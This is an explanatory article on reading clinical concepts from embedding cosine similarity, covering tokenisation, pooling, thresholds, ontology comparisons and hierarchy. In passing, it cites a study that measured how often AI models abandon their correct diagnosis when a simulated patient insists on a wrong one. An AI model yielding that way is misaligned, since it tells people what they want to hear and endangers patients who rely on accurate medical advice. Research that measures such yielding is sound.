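# Reading Clinical Concepts from Embedding Cosine Similarity, and What the Geometry Cannot Show

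## How a clinical term becomes a vector and a cosine score

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into lists of numbers called vectors. A vector that represents a word, a phrase or a whole document is called an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). Medical researchers use it to compare clinical terms, usually to check whether a model treats two terms, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack", as the same thing.

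*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how often nine AI models drop their own diagnosis when a simulated patient insists on a wrong one. Counting those cases required a rule for when two names mean the same disease, so the paper measured the cosine similarity between pairs of names using four medical language models, one of them in two versions. The five cosines for "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" were 0.60, 0.64, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.85. All five are correct, but they differ because each depends on choices about the model, the tokens and how to combine the vectors. A reader who does not know those choices cannot tell whether 0.76 is high or low.

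### Concepts and their names

"Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are two names for one clinical concept, the death of heart muscle that has lost its blood supply. Medical ontologies are expert-made catalogues that record each concept's names and its relations to other concepts. SNOMED CT is a detailed international terminology for recording findings, diagnoses and procedures in patient records. ICD, the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, supplies the codes that hospitals use for statistics and billing. UMLS, the Unified Medical Language System of the US National Library of Medicine, links many such vocabularies through shared concept identifiers. Choi, Chiu and Sontag report in *Learning Low-Dimensional Representations of Medical Concepts* that UMLS contains over 3.1 million concepts, compared with close to 70,000 diagnosis codes in the American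 version of ICD-10.

We can answer the opening question by looking up both names in an ontology. UMLS lists them under one concept, and anyone can check the entry. But doctors and chatbots often produce names that UMLS lacks, such as "Pyogenic hepatic abscesses due to Fusobacterium species". Manoranjan and colleagues therefore used UMLS where they could and cosine similarity for the rest. On cases adapted from US licensing-exam questions, UMLS resolved 81 to 92% of the comparisons for all but one model. On published case reports, where diagnoses have longer and more specific names, it resolved 31 to 80%. Cosine similarity worked well for the abscess diagnosis, giving a reworded version a score of 0.96.

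A single name can also cover several concepts. *SynCABEL* (2026), a method for linking the wording of a text to ontology concepts, removes "discharge" from its list of disorder names because the word can refer to more than one symptom. It then represents each concept by the remaining name that has the highest cosine with the wording in the text. Methods often combine ontologies and cosines this way, but training vectors on text does not guarantee that they will agree with an ontology written by experts.

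### Why similar words get similar vectors

The link between vectors and meaning rests on the distributional idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Choi and colleagues give a clinical example. If one note describes a patient who "complained of" flu-like symptoms and another describes a patient who "reported" them, a program that uses only the surrounding words may place "complained" and "reported" close together.

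The mechanism is easiest to see in word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives every word a single vector. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Word Embeddings for the Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, used its "skip-gram" form, in which a small network learns to predict the neighbours of each word. Every word w has a vector v(w), and every possible neighbour h has a second vector u(h). The predicted probability of meeting h near w is

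P(h | w) = exp(u(h) · v(w)) / Σₖ exp(u(k) · v(w)),

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors until the neighbours that really occur get high probabilities. (Because the full sum is expensive, word2vec in practice compares the true neighbour with a handful of randomly drawn words.)

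If two words have exactly the same neighbours in the same proportions, the best predictions for both are identical, so u(h) · v(w₁) and u(h) · v(w₂) can differ only by a constant that is the same for every h. If the neighbour vectors point in enough different directions, v(w₁) and v(w₂) must then be equal. Real words never match this exactly, so words with similar neighbours end up with vectors that are close but not equal.

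Today's language models are much larger and predict from far longer stretches of text, but the same pressure acts on the vectors they assign to individual tokens. *Probability Signature* (2025) examined groups of tokens with unusually similar embeddings and traced the similarity to the tokens that follow them in the training text, which tend to be the same across a group.

Words can appear in similar contexts without having the same meaning, and this weakness affects everything built on the idea. "Complained" and "reported" are interchangeable in a sentence about flu symptoms, yet they are not synonyms. Sentences about different cancers also look much alike. Wang and colleagues trained or reused vectors from four text collections (Mayo Clinic notes, biomedical articles, an encyclopedia-and-newswire mix and Google News), and "breast" came first in all four lists of words closest to "colon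 cancer".

### Cutting the term into tokens

A program called a tokeniser first cuts a term such as "appendicitis" into tokens, the words and word pieces in the model's fixed vocabulary. Most medical encoders descend from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a version of BERT with about 29,000 tokens. Pieces enter the vocabulary based on how often they occur in a large body of text, regardless of how medical terms are formed. BERT cuts "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", splitting the suffix "-itis", which marks an inflammation.

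Splitting words in the wrong places affects medical vocabulary more than everyday English, because so many medical terms are built from Greek and Latin parts that doctors learn to recognise. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023) shows that BERT splits "nephropathy" into "ne", "ph", "rop" and "athy". PubMedBERT, whose vocabulary comes from biomedical papers, keeps that word whole but splits the rarer "nephroblastoma" into "nephr" and "oblastoma", so "blastoma", the part that means a tumour of immature cells, doesn't get its own token. On about 4,000 biomedical words whose meaningful parts are known, BERT's tokeniser scored 16.2 out of 100 and PubMedBERT's scored 19.2 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong pieces and missing ones.

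### Layers and pooling

Next the model looks up each token's input embedding, a vector fixed at the end of training, in a table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, using the vectors at other positions as well, so that it includes information from the surrounding text. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the larger has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector.

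The larger version therefore produces four vectors for the four tokens of "appendicitis" at the input and four more after each layer, 100 in all. Someone has to choose which of them to treat as "the embedding of appendicitis".

One decision is which layer to take the vector from. Many studies use the last layer, but in a chatbot-type model the last layers prepare the next token, so the final hidden state at "appendicitis" partly reflects whatever word is likely to follow. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of how models handle different languages, uses every layer, starting with the input embeddings. It takes pairs of prompts with the same meaning in English and another language, computes the cosine for each pair, and reports the average and spread at each layer. The averages form a curve across the layers, and a study that reports a single layer shows only one point on it.

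The other decision is how to combine several token vectors into one, which is called pooling. The most common method averages them. Another uses only the vector at a marker that BERT-type models place at the start of every text, and a third uses only the last token's vector. An average of input embeddings is the same for any order of the tokens, so "asthma causing allergy" and "allergy causing asthma" get the same vector. Averages of hidden states reflect word order because the model's layers take it into account, but they still blend information that a model may spread unevenly over several tokens.

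The pooling method can change a score substantially, as Manoranjan and colleagues found when they ran one of their models, SapBERT, both ways. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" scored 0.78 with the start marker and 0.76 with the average. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" (high and low blood pressure) scored 0.46 with the start marker and 0.70 with the average. The choice of pooling therefore determines whether the two blood pressure terms appear well apart or nearly as close as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", even though the model is the same.

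### Computing the cosine

With one vector for each term, the last step is short. For vectors a and b with n entries each,

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

The numerator is the dot product. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count.

This example uses an invented model with three numbers per vector. Its tokeniser splits "myocardial infarction" into three tokens with hidden states (3, 0, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2), and "heart attack" into two with hidden states (0, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3). Averaging the hidden states gives (2, 1, 2) for the first term and (1, 2, 2) for the second. The dot product of these two vectors is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Both have length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling the second vector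 to (2, 4, 4) leaves the cosine unchanged, because the dot product and that vector's length both double.

Changing the pooling changes the result. If the researcher compares only the last token of each term, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3), the cosine is 12/√168, or 0.93. If she compares only the first tokens, (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), it is 1/10, or 0.10. These numbers are made up to exaggerate the effect, but a researcher using a real model has the same choice of pooling.

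Some papers report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, so smaller values mean closer terms. Manoranjan and colleagues report distances, and the scores given here are 1 minus their published values. Labels are not always reliable. A table by Choi and colleagues is labeled "cosine distance", but its values increase as the terms get closer.

### Three things called embeddings

"Embedding" can mean an input embedding, a hidden state or the output of an embedding model, and much confusion comes from applying a finding about one to another.

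A token's input embedding is the same wherever the token appears. It can hold a good deal of general information about the token, averaged over all its uses in the training text, but it cannot separate "cold" the illness from "cold" the temperature because both use the same vector. Word2vec vectors have the same limit.

A hidden state can distinguish between senses of a word because it depends on the sentence. Si and colleagues checked this with 30 sentences containing "cold", some from the web and some from clinical notes. They ran the sentences through four models and reduced each model's 30 vectors for "cold" to two dimensions for plotting. In two versions of BERT, one trained on general text and one further trained on intensive-care notes, the vectors fell into two fairly clear groups, one for the temperature and one for the symptom. In an older model called ELMo, trained on general text,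 the two senses were mixed together. So whether a hidden state carries the sense of a word depends on the model. The mixed plot is weaker evidence than the separated ones, because two groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be separate in the full space.

Embedding models are language models that developers have trained further to give a whole phrase or text one vector and to make the cosine between two such vectors useful. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a typical application. The system cuts discharge summaries and radiology reports into chunks along their section headings and paragraphs, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns each chunk into a vector of 1,536 numbers. When a clinician asks a question, the system embeds it too and retrieves the chunks whose vectors have the highest cosines with the question's vector.

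SapBERT and CODER are embedding models for medical terms, trained with UMLS synonyms. They produced the three highest of the five scores for "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" (0.76, 0.78 and 0.85). BioBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT, which had no such training, produced the two lower scores (0.60 and 0.64). A high score from CODER is therefore due in part to its synonym training.

The cosine score also describes only CODER's embeddings. Manoranjan and colleagues used CODER to compare the diagnoses that the chatbots wrote down, which gave no access to the vectors inside the chatbots. Finding out whether a chatbot places the two names close together would require a separate measurement of its hidden states. Reports that mention "the model's embeddings" often don't specify which model.

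### One term, many vectors

Because hidden states depend on context, a researcher must also choose the text in which the term appears. This can be the bare term, a template such as "The patient has myocardial infarction," or a real note such as "Father died of myocardial infarction at 52, pt denies chest pain." The term's input embeddings are identical in all three, but its hidden states differ, and those from the note may also encode information about fathers, death and denial.

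In BERT-type models, the words on both sides of a term affect its vectors. Chatbot-type models process text from left to right, so only the words before the term affect its vectors, and template words after it don't change the hidden states at the term. When such a model is given the term alone, the first token has no context, which hardly ever happens in a clinical record.

Each set-up measures something different. Embedding the bare term comes closest to showing what the model associates with the name alone. A template holds the context constant across terms, but its own wording also affects the vectors. Sentences from real notes show the term in use, but two terms then differ in their surroundings as well as in themselves. Si and colleagues consider tests that compare words outside any sentence not entirely appropriate for models of this kind. They instead drew 50 sentences from hospital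 notes for each of four words and plotted all the vectors. The clouds for "tylenol" and "motrin", two painkillers, overlapped almost completely, while "pain" was nearby and "herpes" was far away.

Comparing the vectors for several mentions of one term gives a baseline for interpreting the cosine between two terms, which a single pair of vectors cannot provide. If two mentions of "myocardial infarction" in different notes have a cosine of 0.80, then 0.80 between "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" is about as high as anyone could expect. If mentions of "myocardial infarction" instead have cosines of 0.98 with each other, the same 0.80 means that the model represents the two names quite differently.

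### Whether bad splits do harm

Several studies link splitting words into more pieces, such as "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", with worse model performance. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, devised penalty scores for texts with split words and found a statistically significant link with worse performance on several general language tasks. In French, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024), in *How Important Is Tokenization in French Medical Masked Language Models?*, trained models with 16 different tokenisers and tested them on 23 biomedical tasks. The number of pieces per word correlated negatively with scores, at −0.48 on average, but the correlation ranged from −0.88 to slightly above zero depending on the task. Carrino, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2021), in *Biomedical and Clinical Language Models for Spanish*, grouped medical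 terms by number of pieces and found that models recognised them less well as the number rose, with results fluctuating more from seven pieces on.

These findings don't show that splitting a term into pieces causes the worse performance, because a term in seven pieces is usually long and rare and would be hard under any tokeniser. Comparisons between languages have the same problem. *ALEE* (2026), a test of embedding models in many languages, reports correlations of −0.52 to −0.79 between the number of pieces and performance, but it uses the number of pieces as a proxy for how well a model's training covered the language. *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) finds that Arabic medical text is more fragmented than English, and offers this only as a plausible reason for the weaker results in Arabic.

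The better evidence comes from experiments that change only the tokeniser. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built one that splits biomedical words much more sensibly, with an F1 of 48.5 against 19.2 for PubMedBERT's, and trained two otherwise equivalent models, one with each tokeniser. The two performed almost identically. In finding disease names, the model with the better splits scored 86.7 against 87.1 on one standard collection and 85.2 against 84.7 on another. The results for matching names to ontology concepts were just as close. Labrak and colleagues forced some 600 French medical word parts into their tokenisers, which improved the splits considerably but raised scores on only about a quarter of the tasks.

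A case study by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggests that this is because the model's layers largely make up for poor word splitting. PubMedBERT splits "epicarditis" into "epic", "ardi" and "tis". When the researchers compared words by their averaged input embeddings, the closest words were mostly ones that share these pieces, such as "epicardiectomy" and "epicardin". Using the last layer's vector at the start marker instead, they found "perimyocarditis" and "myopericarditis", which have different pieces but a related meaning. Similarly, the neighbours of "neuromodulation" included "immunomodulation" at the input level and "neuroexcitation" at the output level.

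Training seems to let a model compensate when a tokeniser splits words into fragments. *Specialised or Generic?* (2025) compared tokenisers for models of radiology reports, in which a general-purpose tokeniser needed an average of 2.7 tokens per word. Tokenisers built from medical text did clearly better when the models were trained from scratch, but the gap narrowed when the models had already been trained on other text. The paper conjectures that this earlier training lets a model learn how the fragments belong together.

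If a researcher averages input embeddings, the cosine similarity partly reflects shared spelling, which the researcher may mistake for shared meaning. This risk is smaller with hidden states or the outputs of embedding models, at least for words that appeared often in the model's training data.

### From scores to readings

Researchers usually go beyond a single cosine, using a few standard methods to turn cosines into statements about concepts. Each method adds an assumption.

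The simplest way to interpret a cosine score is to set a threshold. Manoranjan and colleagues count two diagnoses as the same when CODER gives them a cosine above 0.85. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" score 0.852, so they count as the same diagnosis. They chose this threshold with the help of 17 pairs they had assembled by hand, and it doesn't carry over to other models. BioBERT gives the same two terms a cosine of 0.60, so they would count as two diseases.

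Other researchers use the cosine score itself as a grade. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, used language models to extract information from pathology and radiology reports, and scored free-text answers, such as the type of disease, by their cosine similarity to human annotators' answers. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one gets partial credit, and the amount depends on the embedding model used.

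The most popular way to read an embedding is to list a term's nearest neighbours. The researcher computes the cosine between the term and every other item in a vocabulary, then lists the items with the highest scores. In the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained on Mayo Clinic notes, the neighbours of "diabetes" are "mellitus", "uncontrolled", "cholesterolemia", "dyslipidemia" and "melitis". The list is persuasive, but it mixes several relations: part of the disease's full name, an adjective, two conditions that often accompany it and a misspelling that clinicians evidently make often. This method also returns neighbours when nothing in the vocabulary is close, as when the Google News vectors returned "splattering_tombstones" for "low blood pressure".

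Two clinical concepts can have a very high cosine without meaning the same thing. Choi and colleagues built vectors for UMLS concepts from their co-occurrence in 20 million clinical notes. The nearest neighbour of non-small-cell lung carcinoma is small cell carcinoma of the lung (cosine 0.956), the disease that the name excludes. Tarceva, a drug for lung cancer, follows at 0.918. A high cosine between these vectors evidently means that the concepts appear in the same patients' notes, which is useful for finding related drugs but misleading for finding synonyms.

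With more terms, researchers compute the cosine of every pair and print the results in a table, often coloured, or use a clustering algorithm to sort the terms into groups. Many then draw the terms as points on a plane. Wang and colleagues plotted 377 medical terms with t-SNE, a widely used method for such maps, and identified a cluster of symptoms and a cluster of antibiotics by eye, without a clustering algorithm.

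Such plots always distort distances. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, whereas a space of 768 dimensions allows 769. A flat map of 20 equally dissimilar terms must therefore place some closer together than others, and a viewer may see groups that do not exist. Principal component analysis, which Si and colleagues used for "cold", keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most and drops the rest, so points far apart in a dropped direction can land on top of each other. t-SNE is designed mainly to keep close neighbours close, so the sizes of its clusters and the gaps between them carry little information. A group on such a map is a reason to check the cosines in the full space, where a few lines of code can test whether its members are closer to one another than to the other terms.

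## How well cosine neighbours match medical categories

A group of terms with high cosine similarity counts as a medical category only if evidence other than the cosines supports it. Researchers compare such groups with clinicians' ratings of term pairs, the categories of an ontology, or expert-made lists of the codes for a disease. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, partly because they use different criteria for whether two terms belong together.

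### Similarity and relatedness

Viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia are similar because both are lung infections with many of the same symptoms. Diabetes and insulin are related but not similar. Diabetes is a disease and insulin is a hormone that doctors give to treat it, so the two are often mentioned together. Similar terms are nearly always related, but many related terms are not similar. A researcher who counts pneumonia patients may want both pneumonias in one group, but a group that joined diabetes to insulin would mix diseases with drugs.

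The University of Minnesota Semantic Relatedness Set (UMNSRS) has ratings for both relatedness and similarity. According to *Semantic relatedness and similarity of biomedical terms*, a study of word2vec vectors, eight medical residents rated 724 pairs of disorders, symptoms and drugs. The final set has 587 pairs with a relatedness score and 566 with a similarity score.

Ratings and cosines are on different scales, so many studies compare only their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings of the same pairs agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and there are n pairs without ties, then

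ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If clinicians rank four pairs 1, 2, 3, 4 and the cosines swap the first two, the squared rank differences sum to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A model whose cosines all lie between 0.7 and 0.9 can still have a ρ of 1, because only the order matters. Other studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. *Semantic similarity in the biomedical domain* warns that the two kinds of coefficient are not comparable.

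In *Projection Word Embedding Model With Hybrid Sampling Training for Classifying ICD-10-CM Codes*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2019) computed Pearson correlations between the cosines of several sets of word2vec vectors and ratings of relatedness and similarity. With vectors trained on biomedical abstracts, the correlations were 0.489 for relatedness and 0.492 for similarity. They were 0.45 and 0.46 with vectors from hospital notes, and 0.28 and 0.30 with vectors from Wikipedia. The cosines followed both ratings about equally but neither closely, since even a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

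Part of the near-tie probably comes from the ratings, since a resident who finds two diseases similar will usually call them related too. *Bio-SimVerb and Bio-SimLex*, which introduces two newer sets of rated word pairs, notes that UMNSRS treats related words as similar. Cleaner ratings would not remove the problem, because describing a pair fully takes two numbers, one for similarity and one for relatedness, and a cosine is only one. If "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" had a cosine of 0.7, and so did "diabetes" and "insulin", a reader could not tell from the cosines that the first pair is similar and the second only related.

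Human raters also disagree, so the correlation between raters is a useful baseline for these results. *Indirect association and ranking hypotheses for literature based discovery* reports that on MiniMayoSRS, a set of about 30 pairs rated at the Mayo Clinic, the average correlation was 0.68 between physicians and 0.78 between medical coders. The abstract-trained vectors of Lin and colleagues reached 0.72 on this set, which is between the two human figures. However, the set is small, and the same vectors reached only 0.51 on the larger MayoSRS set of 101 pairs.

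Scores on the same benchmark may cover different pairs. *Improving medical term embeddings using UMLS Metathesaurus* used only 306 of the 566 UMNSRS similarity pairs because its vocabulary lacked terms in the others. Lin and colleagues instead replaced each missing word with the most similarly spelled word that had a vector.

Related terms can also be far apart. In *Utility of word embeddings from large language models in medical diagnosis*, Yazdani, Henry and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's ada-002 model to embed 152 symptoms of five diseases that are hard to diagnose in children. They checked whether each symptom was closer to the name of its own disease than to the other four names. They used straight-line distance, which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity here because their vectors all have length 1, making the distance √(2(1 − cos)).

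All 18 symptoms of tuberous sclerosis and 12 of the 13 symptoms of rheumatic fever were closest to the name of the correct disease. The same was true for 2 of 63 symptoms of CHARGE syndrome, 1 of 38 for POEMS syndrome, and 0 of 20 for Cowden disease. This may be because the first two names are made of ordinary medical words, while the other three use an acronym or a surname. The symptom closest to "CHARGE syndrome" was "Distinctive CHARGE facies", which repeats part of the name.

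When Yazdani and colleagues replaced each disease name's vector with the average of its symptoms' vectors, 142 of the 152 symptoms were closest to the right disease. This method somewhat favours correct matches, because each symptom contributed to the average for its own disease.

### Clusters against an ontology

Rated pairs test a few hundred terms at most. To test thousands, researchers group the vectors into clusters, usually with the k-means algorithm, and compare the clusters with an ontology's categories. Given only the number of clusters, k-means assigns every vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Normalised mutual information then measures how much a term's cluster reveals about its category, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (a perfect match).

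Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, ran this test on ICD diagnosis codes, using 18 broad disease categories such as neoplasms and diseases of the skin. They embedded the written description of each code with BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical articles, and averaged the token vectors. The clusters matched the categories only partly, with a normalised mutual information of 0.39. On average, codes in the same category were 82% as far apart as codes in different categories.

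The average hides large differences between categories:

| Category | Share of its codes in its main cluster | Share of that cluster belonging to the category |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and childbirth | 90% | 79% |
| Neoplasms | 54% | 92% |
| Circulatory system | 29% | 17% |
| Endocrine and metabolic | 20% | 9% |
| Skin | 18% | 3% |

One likely reason is that descriptions of pregnancy codes tend to mention pregnancy, labour or delivery, while descriptions of endocrine diseases, which range from diabetes to gout, have few words in common.

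Song and colleagues built a second set of vectors that uses the ontology, where each code has a path from a broad category down to the code itself. For E11.2, type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, the path runs through endocrine disease, two levels for diabetes with complications, and type 2 diabetes, and ends at E11.2. Their method, SMI, embeds the description at each of these five levels and adds the vectors. Normalised mutual information rose to 0.77 with these vectors.

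Much of this rise to 0.77 comes from adding the category itself to the vectors. All endocrine codes, for example, receive the same "endocrine disease" vector as one of their five parts, which pulls them together before the clustering starts. The 0.39 is therefore the better guide to what BioBERT's embeddings of the descriptions contain.

A similar problem affects a high score in *Comparing neural language models for medical concept representation and patient trajectory prediction* (Bornet, Proios and colleagues, 2024). They trained vectors on sequences of codes from 431,231 hospital stays, without any descriptions. Clusters from one method, fastText, scored 0.88 for similarity to the official grouping of diagnoses. But fastText also builds each vector from pieces of the code's spelling, such as "S06" in "S060X1", and the first characters of an ICD code indicate its place in the hierarchy.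 Bornet and colleagues chose fastText partly for this reason.

### Finding the codes for a disease

Many researchers only want to find all the codes for one disease, for instance to select patients for a genetic study. In *Phecoder*, Bennett, Tomasi and colleagues (2026) tested nine embedding models on this task. Each model embedded a disease name, such as "eating disorders", and ranked 67,632 ICD codes by the cosine similarity between the name and each code's description. They checked the rankings against PhecodeX, a catalogue in which experts have listed the relevant codes for each disease.

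Recall at 100 is the share of a definition's codes that appear among the 100 highest-ranked codes. Bennett and colleagues left out definitions with ten codes or fewer, about two thirds of the catalogue, because shared wording made them trivial to find. On the remaining 1,125, the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, had a median recall of 0.86. BioLORD, a model trained for medicine, reached 0.81. Qwen's median was highest for pregnancy (0.97) and lowest for symptoms (0.74), followed by genitourinary and musculoskeletal conditions (0.76 each).

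These results look much better than BioBERT's clusters, but the task is more forgiving. The median definition has 28 codes, so a list of 100 that includes all of them also includes 72 others. High recall shows that the right codes are somewhere near the disease name, but not that they form a group with a clear boundary.

The models' lists also differed in the codes they included from outside the PhecodeX definitions. The two best models were both from the Qwen family. Of the PhecodeX codes that either one found, a median of 88% were found by both, compared with only 40% for codes outside the definitions. Combining the nine models' scores raised median recall to 0.89.

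Some of the extra codes were omissions from the catalogue. A clinician reviewed the lists for six psychiatric conditions and marked each code as relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant. For opioid use disorders, the clinician accepted 17 codes that PhecodeX lacks. One code the search found was "Heroin causing adverse effects in therapeutic use", which shares only the word "use" with the disease name.

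Many other codes were related to the condition but were not codes for it. Bennett and colleagues counted the matching patients in the Million Veteran Program, a large US research database. Adding only the codes marked relevant hardly changed the median number of patients, but also adding the "possibly relevant" ones roughly doubled it. Both kinds were on the same cosine-ranked list, and a clinician had to separate them.

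### Terms that occur in the same notes

If cosines mainly measured relatedness, terms that often occur in the same patient's notes should have high cosines. Noori, Mohanty and Manda (2025), in *Semantic Analysis of SNOMED CT Concept Co-occurrences in Clinical Documentation using MIMIC-IV*, compared the two directly. MIMIC-IV is a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. For each pair of SNOMED CT concepts, they measured how much more often the two appeared in one note than chance would predict, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

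NPMI(x, y) = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y).

Here p(x) is the share of notes that mention x, and p(x, y) is the share that mention both x and y. If two concepts each appear in 10% of notes and occur independently, about 1% of notes will mention both, and the NPMI is 0. If 5% mention both, the NPMI is 0.54. The maximum is 1, for concepts that only ever appear together.

Noori and colleagues compared these values with cosines from pretrained models such as BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, and found only a weak relationship. Many pairs with high cosines rarely appeared in the same note. They published no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship is unclear. The cosines also clustered around 0.75, which leaves little variation to correlate with any other measure.

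A weak link between cosine and co-occurrence makes sense if cosines partly reflect similarity, since similar terms are often alternatives. A patient normally has type 1 or type 2 diabetes, not both, so a note about one will rarely include a diagnosis of the other. The meaning of a high cosine depends on how the vectors were built. Choi and colleagues built their concept vectors from co-occurrence, which placed a lung cancer close to the drug that treats it.

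In the same study, Noori and colleagues sorted the concepts into eight clusters with k-means and named the clusters by eye. Several make sense, including one with backache, dizziness, cough and vomiting. But the cluster of laboratory measurements also contains "Inflammatory disorder due to increased blood urate level", which means gout, probably because its name reads like a blood test. The researchers describe the clusters as consistent with clinical knowledge, but they did not score them against SNOMED CT's categories.

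### Parents and children

Ontologies arrange concepts in a hierarchy, which cosine similarity captures poorly. Viral pneumonia is a type of pneumonia, but the cosine between the two terms is the same in both directions because a · b equals b · a. The cosine therefore cannot show which term is broader. Nor can it show whether a close neighbour of "viral pneumonia" is its parent ("pneumonia"), its sibling ("bacterial pneumonia") or one of its subtypes.

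Broad concepts cause a further difficulty, because a broad term can be very close to all its descendants only if the descendants are fairly close to one another, however little they have in common medically. For example, if "disease" has a cosine of 0.9 with two other terms, it is about 26 degrees from each of them, so the two terms are at most 52 degrees apart and their own cosine is at least 0.62.

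Song and colleagues measured how often a code's BioBERT vector was closer to its parent than to unrelated concepts. This happened 85.1% of the time at the top of the ICD hierarchy and 58.6% at the bottom, where codes are most specific and often rare. Training makes a large difference. In a related test of parent and ancestor links, BioBERT had an F-score of 44.2 out of 100 and SapBERT had 67.1, although SapBERT was trained on synonyms, not parent-child links. SMI, which has the hierarchy built in, scored only slightly higher at 69.2.

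BioBERT's vectors contain some information about the hierarchy that the cosine between parent and child misses. Song and colleagues subtracted the parent's vector from the child's, for example "diabetes mellitus" from "diabetes mellitus with renal manifestations". When two children added the same qualification to different parents, the difference vectors had a mean cosine of 0.655, compared with 0.080 when the qualifications differed. Shared wording must account for some of this gap, since the same qualification usually adds the same words.

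Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, used a different geometry for SNOMED CT, placing concepts inside a ball with hyperbolic distance. In this geometry, the same small change in position covers more distance nearer the edge. A hierarchy fits well because the number of concepts grows quickly with each level down, as does the space towards the edge. Training pulls each concept towards its parent, pushes it away from other concepts, and moves broader concepts towards the centre.

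The score for "C is a kind of D" then combines distance with depth:

s(C, D) = −[d(C, D) + λ(‖D‖ − ‖C‖)],

where d is the hyperbolic distance, ‖C‖ and ‖D‖ are the distances from the centre, and λ sets the weight of depth. Take invented values: "viral pneumonia" is 3 from the centre, "pneumonia" is 2 from it, the distance between them is 2, and λ is 0.5. "Viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia" scores −(2 − 0.5) = −1.5, and the reverse scores −(2 + 0.5) = −2.5. Swapping the terms changes the score, which is impossible with a cosine.

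For one test, called OET-CPP, Dilworth and colleagues trained their models on the 2014 version of SNOMED CT and used terms added later as search queries. For each new term, the models had to rank the older concepts with the term's parent or other ancestors first. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked correct answer, so 1 means that a correct answer always came first. It also gives the average position of that answer.

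| Method | Direct parent: mean reciprocal rank | Ancestors up to four steps above the parent: mean reciprocal rank | Same ancestors: average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapBERT, cosine | 0.25 | 0.26 | 2,898 |
| Hyperbolic model, distance only | 0.21 | 0.27 | 60 |
| Hyperbolic model, distance and depth | 0.11 | 0.54 | 11 |

The two hyperbolic rows come from the same trained model, so the difference between them is due to the depth term. The depth term favours broad concepts over specific ones, so it doubled the score for finding any ancestor but halved the score for finding the direct parent. SapBERT and the hyperbolic model without the depth term had almost equal reciprocal ranks. Their average positions differ so much because SapBERT ranked the correct concept far lower when it missed. The hyperbolic model also had the advantage of training on SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

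Cosine remained competitive for the closest matches. On a smaller set of disease terms, SapBERT found direct parents better than any hyperbolic model did, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.38 against 0.31 for the best hyperbolic model. Both test sets are small (167 queries in OET-CPP and 55 in the disease set), so modest differences may not appear with other terms.

### Writing habits

Neighbours also depend on how people write particular kinds of note. In *Writing habits and telltale neighbors*, Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier (2019) used about two million notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston records. The notes were of 15 types, such as discharge summaries, radiology reports and nursing notes. They trained separate concept vectors for each type with a word2vec-style method and compared each concept's five nearest neighbours.

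The researchers first checked whether the neighbours were stable by training the embeddings ten times on the same notes with different random starting points. They kept a concept only if its neighbours overlapped by at least 50% on average between runs. Of 6,381 concepts in discharge summaries, 1,599 passed. In one large set of nursing notes, only 2 of 4,912 did. Most neighbour lists would therefore change substantially if the embeddings were retrained on the same text.

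Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier then compared seven note types that had enough stable concepts. Even when a concept was stable in both note types being compared, its neighbours overlapped less between the two types than between runs on one type, by at least 20 percentage points on average. The neighbours of "diabetes mellitus" in discharge summaries were other names and types of diabetes, while in radiology reports they also included "insulin" and "poorly controlled".

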